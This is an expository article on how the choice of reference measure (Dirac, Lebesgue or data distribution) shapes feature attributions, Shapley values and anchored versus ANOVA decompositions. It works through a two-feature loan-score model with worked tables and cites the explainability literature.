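# Dirac, Lebesgue or data distribution: the choice of reference measure in explanations of model outputs

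## What does it mean to average a model's response over a measure?

In explainable machine learning, a reference measure is the weighting of feature values that a method uses to average a model's output when it treats some inputs as unknown. A trained model normally needs a number for every input, so whoever designs the explanation must choose which values to substitute for the unknown ones and how to weight them. A Dirac measure puts all the weight on one point, the Lebesgue measure spreads it evenly over a range, and the data distribution weights values by how often they occur. For the same model and case, these choices can lead a method to attribute quite different shares of the output to a feature.

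The practice is widespread. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 explanation methods that simulate removing features, including SHAP and LIME, two of the most widely used. Occlusion and RISE, which explain image classifiers, replace removed features with zeros. The 2010 version of IME averages uniformly over possible values, and KernelSHAP averages over values from the data. A few methods train a separate model for every set of features and so need no reference measure.

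### A loan score with the income missing

Take a lender whose model scores applicants from 0 to 100. It uses two features, which are simply the measured quantities that go into the model: income x₁ and savings x₂, both on a scale where 1 stands for 100,000 dollars. The formula is invented, for the sake of easy arithmetic:

f(x₁, x₂) = 50x₁² + 50x₁x₂

The model response is the number f returns. An applicant with an income of 0.8 and savings of 0.6 gets 32 + 24 = 56.

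Now suppose that the income is unknown. The savings stay at 0.6, but the model still needs a value for income as its first input. Any candidate value t gives a hybrid input (t, 0.6), which combines the applicant's savings with an income from somewhere else and may not resemble anyone in the lender's files. The model response is g(t) = 50t² + 30t, a different score for each t. To get a single answer to "what would the score be without the income?", one has to weight the candidates.

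A measure sets the weights in an average by assigning sizes to sets of values, and the sizes of separate sets add up. To integrate a function against a measure, we cut the range of values into small pieces, multiply the function's value on each piece by the size of that piece, add the products, and let the pieces shrink. If the sizes total 1, the integral is an average.

The Dirac measure at a point r, written δᵣ, gives size 1 to every set that contains r and size 0 to every other set. Integrating a function against it returns the function's value at r. The applicant's score is g(0) = 0 when the reference point is zero income and g(0.4) = 20 when it is 0.4.

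The Lebesgue measure is ordinary length (area in two dimensions, volume in three). The range from 0 to 1 has length 1, so the average is ∫₀¹ (50t² + 30t) dt, or about 31.7. The whole number line has infinite length, and no even spread of weight over it can total 1. To average with Lebesgue measure, someone must therefore first choose two end points and divide by the distance between them. This choice affects the answer. If the lender had stopped the range at 50,000 dollars, the average would have been about 11.7.

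To average over the data distribution, suppose the lender's files hold four earlier applicants with incomes of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. The four hybrid inputs score 8, 8, 13.5 and 67.5, which average 24.25. The applicants' mean income is 0.4, but the score at that income was 20. The two scores differ because the model's response curves upward in income, and the average of a curved function generally differs from its value at the average input.

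The data distribution lies between the Lebesgue and Dirac measures. If incomes have a probability density p, the average is ∫ g(t)p(t) dt, a Lebesgue integral in which some parts of the range count more than others. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, likewise interpret a density as a weight function over the input space. A Dirac measure has no density because it puts all its weight on a single point, which has zero length.

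In practice p is unknown, so we average over a background sample, a finite set of rows from the data. The measure is then an equal mixture of Dirac measures, with weight one quarter at each of the four incomes above. With a single row, it is a Dirac measure. The weights can also be unequal. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that randomly drawn rows carry equal weight, but the common shortcut of compressing the data into clusters with K-means gives weights that depend on the clusters, and so a different target for the explanation.

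### The two roles of the Dirac measure

All of these calculations, including the ones with Lebesgue measure and with data, used a Dirac measure to fix savings at 0.6. The measure on pairs of values was ν ⊗ δ₀.₆, where ν is the measure used for the unknown income and ⊗ combines measures on separate features into one measure on both. Nearly every method that explains a single case uses a Dirac measure in this first role, to hold the known features at their observed values.

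The second role is to stand in for the unknown features, and methods differ in the measure ν they use for this. The explanation depends on a reference point only when ν is itself a Dirac measure. The contrast between Dirac, Lebesgue and data distribution applies only to this second role.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau give a measure for linear models that, with two features and f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, is δ_{x₁} ⊗ δ₀. It holds feature 1 at its observed value and feature 2 at zero, so a Dirac measure fills both roles. The integral is w₁x₁, the coefficient times the value. They also give a measure that yields the coefficient w₁ alone. It still holds feature 2 at zero, but it varies feature 1 from 0 to 1 under twice the Lebesgue measure (twice, because the average of x₁ on that range is one half). This measure uses no observed value, so the first role is empty, and the result describes the model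 and is the same for every applicant.

### Attribution as a choice of measures

Taimeskhanov and Garreau base a general account of attribution on measures. An attribution is the number a method assigns to a feature for its part in the model's response. They start with the simplest model they could think of, a function that returns 1 inside a rectangle (a, b] × (c, d] and 0 outside it. If the observed x₁ falls between a and b, feature 1 receives an attribution of d − c, the length of the rectangle's other side; otherwise it receives 0. Likewise, feature 2 receives b − a if x₂ falls between c and d, and 0 otherwise. Feature 1's attribution grows with d − c because, when (c, d] covers nearly the whole range of feature 2, the output depends mainly on whether feature 1 lies between a and b.

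From there they build up. A grid of small rectangles, each with the model's value at its corner, approximates any continuous model on the unit square. If the attribution of a sum of models is the sum of their attributions, the approximation has an attribution too, and as the grid becomes finer it converges to

φ₁ = ∫₀¹ f(x₁, y) dy  and  φ₂ = ∫₀¹ f(y, x₂) dy

The measure behind φ₁ is δ_{x₁} ⊗ Lebesgue, which combines a Dirac measure on feature 1 with the Lebesgue measure on feature 2. For φ₂, the Lebesgue measure is on feature 1 and the Dirac measure is on feature 2. Taimeskhanov and Garreau note that the resulting average is the partial dependence function under a uniform distribution. This function is an older tool that plots the average response against one feature, and its usual form replaces the Lebesgue part with the distribution of the data.

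For the loan applicant, φ₁ = 52 and φ₂ is about 31.7, which sum to 83.7, well above the score of 56. Many methods rule out such a mismatch by imposing completeness, which requires attributions to add up to the difference between the response to the case and the response to a reference point. Taimeskhanov and Garreau deliberately drop this rule. They argue that completeness, linearity and the rule that an unused feature gets zero together push an attribution towards one particular formula, the gradient of the model times the distance from the reference point. For attributions that respond stably to changes in the model, they prove a bound on the difference from this formula. But the bound grows with the model's curvature and with the number of features, so it allows large differences when the model is strongly curved, and the case against completeness is weaker there than the general conclusion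 suggests.

The broader result does not depend on rectangles. Taimeskhanov and Garreau apply the Riesz–Markov theorem, a classical result of functional analysis, to attributions of continuous models on the unit cube with d features. If the attribution is linear in the model and continuous in a certain sense, then for each case x and each feature j there is exactly one signed measure μ with

φⱼ(x, f) = ∫ f(y) dμ(y)

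"Signed" means the measure may give some regions negative weight. The measure depends on the feature and the case, but not on the model. Under these two assumptions, choosing an attribution method is equivalent to choosing a family of measures.

Linearity means that if a lender adds two scoring models together, each feature's attribution in the combined model is the sum of its attributions in the two, and that doubling a model doubles every attribution. This lets us explain a model by adding up the explanations of its parts. It also excludes some reasonable proposals, such as an axiom in the literature that requires a feature's importance in a linear model to be the square of its coefficient, so that doubling the model quadruples the importance.

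Continuity requires that if a sequence of models approaches f, their attributions approach those of f. The distance between two models is the largest difference between their responses anywhere on the cube. Without continuity, the sums over ever finer grids need not converge to the attribution of f. An attribution that is never negative for a model with no negative responses is automatically continuous, and its measure has no negative weights.

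The assumption rules out more than it seems to. Gradients fail it because a ripple of tiny height can have a steep slope. Integrated Gradients, a popular method that adds up a model's slopes along the straight line from a reference point to the case, also fails it when there are two or more features. Adding the ripple 0.01 · sin(10,000(x₁ − x₂)) to any model changes no response by more than 0.01. Yet along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the ripple's slope is always 100 in x₁ and −100 in x₂, so the attribution of feature 1 rises by 100 and that of feature 2 falls by 100. Integrated Gradients uses a reference point, but it is not an average of model responses over any fixed measure, and the theorem does not apply to it.

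The way of measuring distance also determines whether Dirac measures are admissible. *GRALIS* (2026) derives a related integral form, likewise from linearity and continuity and without completeness, but measures closeness by mean square. Mean square relative to length does not register changes at single points, and even a spike of height 1 and width 0.0001 has a mean square of at most 0.0001, though it changes the response at its peak by 1. Evaluation at a reference point is therefore discontinuous under mean square. It is continuous when closeness is measured by the largest difference, which is why the framework of Taimeskhanov and Garreau can include both point masses and densities.

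Loan scores often come from decision trees, whose responses jump from one value to another. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to them, but the construction still does. A tree is already a finite sum of functions that are constant on boxes, so once one has chosen an attribution for each box, linearity determines the attribution for the whole tree without taking a limit.

### The value function and the Shapley value

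With many features one can ask what the response would be with any subset of them known. The value function v collects the answers. For a set S of known features,

v(S) = ∫ f(x_S, z_rest) dν(z)

where x_S holds the observed values of the features in S and z_rest the values of all the others, taken from the reference measure ν. Under a Dirac measure at r this is one evaluation of the model, f(x_S, r_rest). Under a background sample it is a plain average over hybrid inputs, one for each row. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the single-reference version as the deterministic limit of the averaged one. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, likewise put a fixed baseline, a uniform distribution on a bounded box and several uses of the data into one formula in which only the distribution changes. (The formula above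 is marginal averaging, which ignores the known values when drawing the unknown ones; conditional averaging takes them into account.)

A value function has 2ᵈ entries for d features, too many to show anybody. The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its participants, reduces them to one number per feature. Let the features become known one at a time, record how much v changes when feature i arrives, and average that change over all possible orders of arrival:

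φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. With two features there are just two orders, and the formula shrinks to

φ₁ = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

φ₂ = ½ [v({2}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1, 2}) − v({1})]

Here ∅ is the empty set, meaning that no input values are known. Adding the two lines gives v({1, 2}) − v(∅), so the Shapley values sum to the difference between the actual response and the reference average. Some definitions, such as the one in *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence* (Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti, 2024), subtract v(∅) from every entry at the start. This doesn't change the Shapley values, because they depend only on differences between entries.

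To apply these formulas to the loan example, let the four earlier applicants have savings of 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.8, in the same order as their incomes. The reference point is the applicants' mean, (0.4, 0.4), and the Lebesgue measure covers the unit square.

| Reference measure | v(∅) | v(income) | v(savings) | v(both) | Shapley value, income | Shapley value, savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
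| Dirac at (0.4, 0.4) | 16 | 48 | 20 | 56 | 34 | 6 |
| Lebesgue on the unit square | 29.17 | 52 | 31.67 | 56 | 23.58 | 3.25 |
| Background sample of four | 23.5 | 48 | 24.25 | 56 | 28.13 | 4.38 |

The model and the applicant are the same in every row, but the attribution to income ranges from about 24 to 34 points depending on the reference measure.

Shapley's theorem does not help in choosing among the rows, because it takes v as given. As Borgonovo and colleagues restate it, the Shapley value is the only division that distributes the full total, treats interchangeable participants alike, and adds up when two games are combined. People cite this uniqueness result as a reason to use Shapley values, but Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that different ways of building v from a model lead to very different attributions. In their view,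 this makes the uniqueness claim meaningless.

The row for the background sample also fits the description of a sample as a mixture of Dirac measures. With each earlier applicant in turn as the single reference point, the Shapley value of income is 42, 45, 37.5 and −12. These values average 28.125, which is rounded in the table. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that, under marginal averaging, the Shapley value against a background sample is always the plain average of the Shapley values against its rows. It also notes that for a linear model, the mean row can be used as a single reference instead. The loan model is linear in savings but not in income, so the mean row and the full sample agree on 48 when only income is known, but give 20 and 24.25 when only savings are known.

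Shapley values of this sort are linear in the model and continuous in the sense of Taimeskhanov and Garreau, so each must be an integral against a signed measure. With two features one can write the measure for income down directly from the formula for φ₁:

μ₁ = ½ (δ_{x₁} ⊗ ν₂) + ½ δₓ − ½ (ν₁ ⊗ δ_{x₂}) − ½ ν

Here ν₁ and ν₂ are the parts of the reference measure for each feature, and δₓ is the Dirac measure at the applicant. The positive terms hold income at its observed value, and the negative terms draw it from the reference measure. The weights sum to zero, whereas the measure in the two-feature integral formula sums to 1. So if a model gives every applicant a score of 50, the integral formula assigns 50 to each feature, and the Shapley value assigns zero to both.

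## How does the measure decide what counts as a main effect or an interaction?

The main effect of income is the part of the score due to income by itself, and the interaction effect is the part due to income and savings jointly. The model's formula doesn't determine these parts, because the same model can be written in several ways. The loan model is written as 50x₁² + 50x₁x₂, where x₁ is income and x₂ is savings. If each term is read as a separate effect, the applicant with an income of 0.8 and savings of 0.6 gets 32 points from income alone, 24 from the interaction and none from savings alone. Writing the model as 50x₁² + 20x₁ + 50x₁(x₂ − 0.4) leaves every applicant's score the same, but the same reading now gives 48 points to income alone and 8 to the interaction. A usable rule therefore has to depend on the model's outputs and not on how the formula is written, and the standard rules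 need a reference measure to do this.

### One averaging operator for each feature

Frances Kuo, Ian Sloan, Grzegorz Wasilkowski and Henryk Woźniakowski published a general rule for decomposing functions in 2010, which Ba, Melnyk and colleagues (2024) restate in *Sparse additive function decompositions facing basis transforms*. For each feature j, the rule uses an operator Pⱼ that removes a function's dependence on xⱼ, for instance by averaging over xⱼ. If the function already does not depend on xⱼ, the operator must leave it unchanged. The order of the operators must not matter, so averaging over income and then savings has to give the same result as averaging over savings first.

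To find the effect of a set u of features, average out all the features outside u, then subtract the effects of all the smaller sets inside u:

f_u = P₋ᵤ f − Σ f_v  (sum over all v inside u, except u itself)

Here P₋ᵤ applies the operators of every feature that is not in u. With two features there are four effects:

f_∅ = P₁P₂f

f₁ = P₂f − P₁P₂f

f₂ = P₁f − P₁P₂f

f₁₂ = f − P₁f − P₂f + P₁P₂f

The four effects add up to f, since every term subtracted in one line is added in another. At the explained case, averaging out the features outside S gives the value function v(S), so all four effects can be computed from v. The main effect of income is v(income) − v(∅). The interaction is v(both) − v(income) − v(savings) + v(∅), which is the change in the response from knowing both features minus the sum of the changes from knowing each alone. Game theorists call these differences Harsanyi dividends,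 and Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2022), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, use them to connect SHAP with an older statistical literature.

The formula leaves the choice of operator Pⱼ open, and the reference measure determines it. If Pⱼ replaces xⱼ with a fixed value cⱼ, it averages over a Dirac measure, and the result is the anchored decomposition with reference point c. If Pⱼ integrates over the range of xⱼ with uniform weight, the result is the ANOVA (analysis of variance) decomposition. Goda (2013), in *On the separability of multivariate functions*, presents both as special cases of the formula by Kuo and colleagues.

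Both versions are older than the formula. The ANOVA version goes back to the statistician Wassily Hoeffding in 1948, and the mathematician Ilya Sobol' later used it to measure how sensitive a model is to each of its inputs. Rabitz and Alış (1999), in *General foundations of high-dimensional model representations*, brought the two versions together for the study of physical systems with many inputs. They called the general approach high-dimensional model representation (HDMR) and its two forms ANOVA-HDMR and cut-HDMR. Cut-HDMR is the anchored form, which uses the model's values along lines and planes cut through the reference point.

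For the loan applicant, the effects are as follows.

| Reference measure | Constant | Main effect, income | Main effect, savings | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirac at (0, 0) | 0 | 32 | 0 | 24 |
| Dirac at (0.4, 0.4) | 16 | 32 | 4 | 4 |
| Lebesgue on the unit square | 29.17 | 22.83 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Background sample of four | 23.5 | 24.5 | 0.75 | 7.25 |

Reading the effects off the original formula gives the same result as choosing zero income and zero savings as the reference point. The other measures move most of the 24 interaction points to other terms.

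### A product on the unit square

The mechanism is easier to see in the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, with both features between 0 and 1 and the case at (1, 1), where the response is 1. For a reference point (c₁, c₂), the formula gives

f_∅ = c₁c₂,  f₁ = c₂(x₁ − c₁),  f₂ = c₁(x₂ − c₂),  f₁₂ = (x₁ − c₁)(x₂ − c₂)

Under the uniform measure, P₁f = x₂/2, P₂f = x₁/2 and P₁P₂f = 1/4. The main effects are therefore (x₁ − 1/2)/2 and (x₂ − 1/2)/2, and the interaction is (x₁ − 1/2)(x₂ − 1/2). At the case (1, 1), the results are:

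| Reference measure | Constant | Main effect 1 | Main effect 2 | Interaction | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirac at (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Dirac at (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Dirac at (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Dirac at (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Dirac at (1/2, 1/2) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 and 3/8 |
| Uniform on the unit square | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 and 3/8 |

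With the reference at (0, 0), raising one feature to 1 leaves the response at 0 because the other feature is still 0. The response rises only when both features change, so all of it is interaction. With the reference at (1, 0), the first feature is already 1, so raising the second is enough to take the response from 0 to 1. The same response of 1 is now a main effect of feature 2. With the reference at (1, 1), there is no change to explain, and the constant term equals the whole response.

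The interaction f₁₂ = (x₁ − c₁)(x₂ − c₂) is the signed area of the rectangle with the reference point and the case at opposite corners. For other smooth models, the interaction is the integral over this rectangle of the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂, which measures how much the slope in one feature changes as the other feature changes. The mixed derivative is 50 everywhere in the loan model, so the interaction is 50 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 24 when the reference point is zero and 50 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 4 when it is the applicants' mean. A reference point close to the case limits the interaction because the rectangle is small. A bound by Ba and colleagues implies that on the unit square the interaction of two features, whether anchored or ANOVA, never exceeds the largest absolute value of the mixed derivative.

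The last two rows of the table agree because the product x₁x₂ is linear in each feature when the other is fixed, which isn't true of models in general. A linear function a + bt has an average of a + b/2 over t from 0 to 1, which is also its value at t = 1/2. Averaging out the features one at a time therefore gives the midpoint value at each step. The argument works for any number of features, as long as the model is linear in each one separately and the features are independent under the measure.

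The midpoint no longer matches the uniform measure once a feature enters the model nonlinearly. For f = x₁², the midpoint gives a constant of 1/4 and the uniform measure gives 1/3, so the main effect at x₁ = 1 is 3/4 in the first case and 2/3 in the second. The loan model also contains the square of income. With the midpoint (0.5, 0.5), its interaction is 1.5 and its main effect of savings is 2.5, just as under the uniform measure. But the main effect of income is 27 instead of 22.83, because the squared term contributes to no other effect. Models built from decision trees or neural networks are rarely linear in each feature, so a central reference point is not a reliable substitute for an average for them.

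### Whether an interaction exists at all

The measure changes the size of an interaction, but under the conditions of Kuo and colleagues it cannot create one when the model is additive. If f(x₁, x₂) = g(x₁) + h(x₂), every term in the formula for f₁₂ cancels, whichever measure the operators use. The general theorem extends this to larger sets of variables. If f can be written in any way without effects for a set u and all the sets that contain u, the formula also gives zero effects for those sets.

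Goda turns this into a test for whether a model is separable, meaning that it splits into a sum of functions of separate groups of features. With two features, the model is separable if and only if

f(x₁, x₂) + f(z₁, z₂) − f(x₁, z₂) − f(z₁, x₂) = 0

for all pairs of points x and z. The left side is the anchored interaction at x with reference point z. For x₁x₂ it equals (x₁ − z₁)(x₂ − z₂), which is zero at (1, 1) for the reference point (1, 0) but not for every pair of points. An interaction of zero for one case and one reference point is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

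In *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, Gevaert and Saeys (2024) prove that each function has a unique smallest collection of feature sets such that the function is a sum of terms, each using only the features in one set. For x₁ + x₂x₃, the collection consists of {1} and {2, 3}. It is the same under every reference measure. Marginal averaging produces interactions only among features that appear together in one of these sets, but conditional averaging can produce an interaction even for a model that uses a single feature.

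### Variances that add up

If the features are independent and uniform, the variances of the ANOVA effects add up to the variance of the model response, which is generally not true of the anchored effects. Goda gives a short proof. An effect averages to zero over any one of its own features, because subtracting the lower-order effects has already removed that average. For any two different effects, at least one feature belongs to only one of them. Averaging their product over that feature first gives zero, so the whole product averages to zero, which means the two effects are orthogonal. When f is squared to compute its variance, the products of different effects therefore average to zero, and only the squares remain.

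When x₁ and x₂ are uniform on the unit interval, each has variance 1/12. In the product x₁x₂, the main effect of x₁ is (x₁ − 1/2)/2, which has a quarter of that variance, or 3/144, and the main effect of x₂ has the same variance. The interaction has variance (1/12)² = 1/144. These three variances sum to 7/144, which matches the variance of x₁x₂ computed directly as its mean square minus its squared mean, 1/9 − 1/16.

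These shares are the basis of Sobol' indices, which measure how much of the variance a feature or group of features accounts for. Each feature of x₁x₂ accounts for 3/7 of the variance by itself and 4/7 with the interaction included. These indices describe the whole range of inputs, but the effects at a single input can have different proportions. At (1, 1), the two main effects and the interaction are all 1/4, although their variances are in the ratio 3 : 3 : 1.

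With the reference point at (1, 1) and the inputs still varying uniformly, the anchored effects are x₁ − 1, x₂ − 1 and (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1), with variances of 12/144, 12/144 and 7/144. These sum to 31/144, more than four times the variance of the model. Each main effect has a covariance of −6/144 with the interaction, so the interaction tends to be low where a main effect is high. Each covariance enters the model's variance twice, which brings 31/144 down to 7/144. Dividing each variance by the sum would still give percentages, but they would not be shares of the model's variance.

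The variances of a decomposition's effects can sum to the model's total variance even if the decomposition is not the ANOVA one. For example, with the reference point at (0, 0), both main effects of x₁x₂ have variance 0 and the interaction has variance 7/144. The sum is right because only one effect is nonzero, and a reader would conclude that interaction accounts for all of the variation in the model.

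Orthogonality also matters when simplifying a model by dropping its interactions. Without its interaction, the ANOVA decomposition of x₁x₂ is x₁/2 + x₂/2 − 1/4, which has a mean squared error of 1/144. No other sum of one-feature functions has a lower error, because the difference between the two sums is orthogonal to the interaction and can only add to the error. With a reference point at (0, 0) or (1, 1), dropping the interaction gives a mean squared error of 16/144.

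These results require the features to be independent, but not uniform. Goda notes that one can replace each feature with its cumulative probability, which is uniform between 0 and 1. For example, an income would become its percentile among incomes, and the proof would apply unchanged. The method has been extended to dependent features, but the simple formula no longer holds for them.

A Dirac measure is also a product of separate measures on the features, so the proof holds for it too, but the result is trivial. Every effect except the constant is zero at the reference point, so all the variances under the Dirac measure are zero and the sum is 0 = 0. Additivity is informative only when the measure spreads its weight over more than one point.

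### What the anchored form offers instead

Computing an anchored decomposition for one case means evaluating the model at 2ᵈ hybrid inputs, one for each set of features, then adding and subtracting the results. Two features take four evaluations. The calculation involves no integrals and has no sampling error. An ANOVA decomposition needs an average over the unknown features for every set except the full one, and if these integrals can't be solved analytically, estimating them takes many model runs. The anchored decomposition also exists for any function, whereas Ba and colleagues state the ANOVA version for functions with a finite integral.

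Rabitz and Alış describe cut-HDMR as the computationally more efficient of the two. They also argue that only low-order effects matter in most well-defined physical systems, and report that the few lowest orders were often enough for good accuracy in tests on several systems. Leaving out the higher-order effects greatly reduces the number of model runs. A model with 10 features has 1,024 sets of features, but only 56 of them contain two features or fewer, so 56 runs give all the anchored effects up to pairs. Averaging over 100 reference points instead of one would take up to 5,600 runs.

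An anchored effect is zero when any of its features equals its reference value, so an anchored decomposition that stops at pairs reproduces the model exactly for every input that differs from the reference point in at most two features. The error can be large for inputs that differ in more features. A decomposition that stops at main effects can already have a large error when two features differ. For x₁x₂ and the reference point (0, 0), the anchored constant and main effects predict 0 everywhere, so their error at (1, 1) is 1. The ANOVA constant and main effects predict 3/4 there, an error of 1/4.

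How much the saving matters depends on the model. Herren and colleagues point out that sensitivity analysis typically deals with physics or engineering models that take a long time to run but have few inputs. Machine-learning models run quickly and often have hundreds or thousands of features. For them, the bigger obstacle is that both decompositions involve 2ᵈ sets of features, and a hundredfold increase in computation from averaging may be tolerable.

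### Averaging over reference points

The two decompositions are closely linked. Draw a reference point at random from the uniform distribution, compute the anchored effects, and repeat. The averages of these effects are the ANOVA effects:

f_u (ANOVA) = ∫ f_u (anchored at c) dν(c)

Ba and colleagues give a short proof of this for the uniform measure. Each anchored effect adds and subtracts model responses at hybrid inputs. Because averaging is linear, each response can be averaged separately, and its average is the corresponding term in the ANOVA formula.

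For x₁x₂ one can check it directly. The anchored interaction is (x₁ − c₁)(x₂ − c₂). If c₁ and c₂ vary independently with mean 1/2, its average is (x₁ − 1/2)(x₂ − 1/2), the ANOVA interaction. The table for x₁x₂ contains another check. Its first four rows use the corners of the square as reference points, and their effects average to 1/4 in every column, the same as under the uniform measure. Drawing a corner at random amounts to tossing one fair coin for each feature. For a model that is linear in each feature, any independent measure with mean 1/2 gives the same effects. (The interaction of 1/4 is thus an average of one 1 and three 0s, which the single figure does not reveal.)

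Gevaert and Saeys state the identity for any reference distribution under marginal averaging and credit it to Merrick and Taly (2020). The identity explains why Shapley values computed against a background sample are plain averages of those computed against each of its rows, because every effect used to compute them is averaged the same way. But the averaged effects are ANOVA effects only if the features are independent under the reference distribution.

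In the background sample of four earlier applicants, those with high incomes also tended to have high savings. The loan applicant's interaction is 12, 6, 10 and 1 when anchored at each of the four in turn, which averages to the 7.25 in the loan table. Pairing every income in the sample with every savings figure removes the correlation, and the average over all 16 combinations is 4. The correlation would add the same 3.25 points to the interaction of every applicant, even one with exactly average income and savings, for whom the average over the 16 combinations is zero.

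The whole-row average does not fit the formula by Kuo and colleagues because their operators remove one feature at a time. Removing income and then savings uses separate draws, while removing both at once uses whole rows and keeps the two figures together. Gevaert and Saeys call a removal rule separable if both procedures give the same result. For rules that are linear in the model, they prove that separability holds exactly when decomposing an effect a second time returns only that effect. The interaction of 7.25 points fails this test because decomposing it again would yield a constant and main effects.

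To cover such cases, Gevaert and Saeys allow a separate removal rule for every set of features instead of requiring one operator per feature. They require only that the result not depend on the removed features and that removing no features leave the function unchanged. They subtract lower-order effects as before. They prove that every way of splitting functions into effects of feature sets comes from some choice of removal rules, so any disagreement about how to split a model is also a disagreement about how to remove features from it.

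### How Shapley values share out an interaction

In the two-feature formula for the Shapley value, replacing the entries of v with effects gives

φ₁ = f₁ + ½ f₁₂  and  φ₂ = f₂ + ½ f₁₂

Each feature keeps its main effect and receives half of the interaction. With more features, Gevaert and Saeys give the general form

φᵢ = Σ f_S / |S|  (sum over all sets S that contain i)

so an interaction among three features goes to them in thirds. The constant goes to nobody. The equal shares follow from the random order in which features become known. An interaction among k features shows up in the value function only when the last of the k arrives, and that feature then gets credit for all of it. Each of the k features is equally likely to be last.

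In an example from Gevaert and Saeys, f = x₁ + x₂ + x₂x₃. The response at (3, 4, 5) is 27. With a reference point of zero, the main effects of the three features are 3, 4 and 0, and the interaction of features 2 and 3 is 20. Shapley values split that interaction equally between the two features, which gives 3, 14 and 10. If only the third coordinate of the reference point changes, from 0 to 5, the interaction disappears, the main effect of feature 2 grows to 24, and the same rule gives Shapley values of 3, 24 and 0.

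Other attribution methods divide interactions differently. Some include one feature alone and record the change, v({i}) − v(∅), which is the main effect with no share of any interaction. In its simplest form for tabular data, occlusion removes one feature from the full input and records the drop. The result is the feature's main effect plus all of every interaction it takes part in. The three rules compare as follows for x₁x₂ at (1, 1).

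| Attribution rule | Share of the interaction per feature | Each feature, Dirac at (0, 0) | Each feature, uniform measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include one feature alone | none | 0 | 1/4 |
| Shapley value | half | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Remove one feature | all | 1 | 1/2 |

The rules differ only in how they treat interactions, so they disagree most under the measure that makes the interaction largest. Under the Dirac measure at (0, 0), a feature's attribution ranges from 0 to 1 depending on the rule. Under the uniform measure, it ranges from 1/4 to 1/2. Under the Dirac measure at (1, 0), there is no interaction in this case, so all three rules attribute 0 to feature 1 and 1 to feature 2.

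The sharing formula can also speed up the computation of Shapley values. PDD-SHAP, an earlier method by Gevaert and Saeys, approximates a model's low-order effects once, then adds up the right fractions of them for each new case. If the effects of larger feature sets are small, this greatly reduces the computation needed for each explanation. Whether they are small depends partly on the measure. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), keeping only main effects would give each feature 1/4 under the uniform measure, compared with a true Shapley value of 3/8. With the reference point at (0, 0), it would give each feature zero, compared with a true value of 1/2.

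## What does an explanation against a single reference point say?

With a single reference point r, an explanation accounts for f(x) − f(r), the difference between the model's outputs for two inputs. The loan applicant with an income of 0.8 and savings of 0.6 scores 56. If the reference point is the earlier applicants' mean, (0.4, 0.4), its score is 16, and the Shapley values divide the 40-point difference into 34 for income and 6 for savings. Anyone with access to the model can check the total by entering both inputs. An explanation against the background sample instead compares the applicant's score with an average of 23.5, although none of the four applicants in the sample scored between 7.5 and 76.5.

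The lender can also choose the reference point to suit the person asking. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that rejected loan applicants have more use for an explanation that covers only what they can change, such as finishing high school, and not their age. Using a reference point with the applicant's own age leaves age out of the explanation. If the loan applicant can save more but cannot earn more, the lender could use (0.8, 0.9), which scores 68. The applicant scores 12 points less, and savings account for all 12.

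### Baseline Shapley and its axioms

Sundararajan and Najmi call the Shapley value against a single reference point Baseline Shapley. Each entry of its value function is the model's output for one input, so the calculation needs no data beyond the case and the reference point. The method comes from cost sharing, a branch of economics that studies how to divide the cost of a service among users with different demands. Economists call the method Shapley–Shubik.

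Shapley's uniqueness theorem concerns participants who are either present or absent. But features can take many values, and Sundararajan and Najmi point out that infinitely many attribution methods then satisfy the standard axioms (the first four in the table). They add the last two axioms to get a unique method.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Completeness | The attributions add up to f(x) − f(r). |
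| Dummy | A feature that the model ignores gets zero. |
| Linearity | The attributions for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of their attributions. |
| Symmetry | Two features that are interchangeable in the model, with equal values in the case and equal values in the reference point, get equal attributions. |
| Affine scale invariance | Changing a feature's unit or zero point changes nothing, if the model, the case and the reference point all change with it. |
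| Demand monotonicity | If the response never falls as a feature rises, then raising that feature in the case never lowers its attribution. |

Baseline Shapley satisfies the dummy axiom, which requires zero credit for any feature the model ignores, because switching such a feature to its reference value never changes the model's output. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model to the records of 442 diabetes patients, and the model ignored seven of the ten features. Baseline Shapley gave all seven zero credit, whereas conditional averaging can give credit to ignored features.

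Scale invariance means that a temperature gets the same attribution in Celsius as in Fahrenheit, provided you also convert the reference point. People who use zero as the reference value on both scales can easily overlook this condition, but zero degrees Fahrenheit is about −18 degrees Celsius.

The uniqueness proof turns the explanation of a model into two cost-sharing problems. Sundararajan and Najmi use scale invariance to shift and flip the features so that the reference point is zero and the case has no negative values. In cost-sharing theory, costs never fall when demand rises, but most models' responses can fall when a feature rises. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore write the model as the difference between two functions that never fall. For example, x₁ − x₂ is the difference between 2x₁ and x₁ + x₂. By linearity, each attribution is then the difference between two cost shares. A 1999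 theorem by the economists Eric Friedman and Hervé Moulin shows that only the Shapley–Shubik method satisfies the axioms for cost shares.

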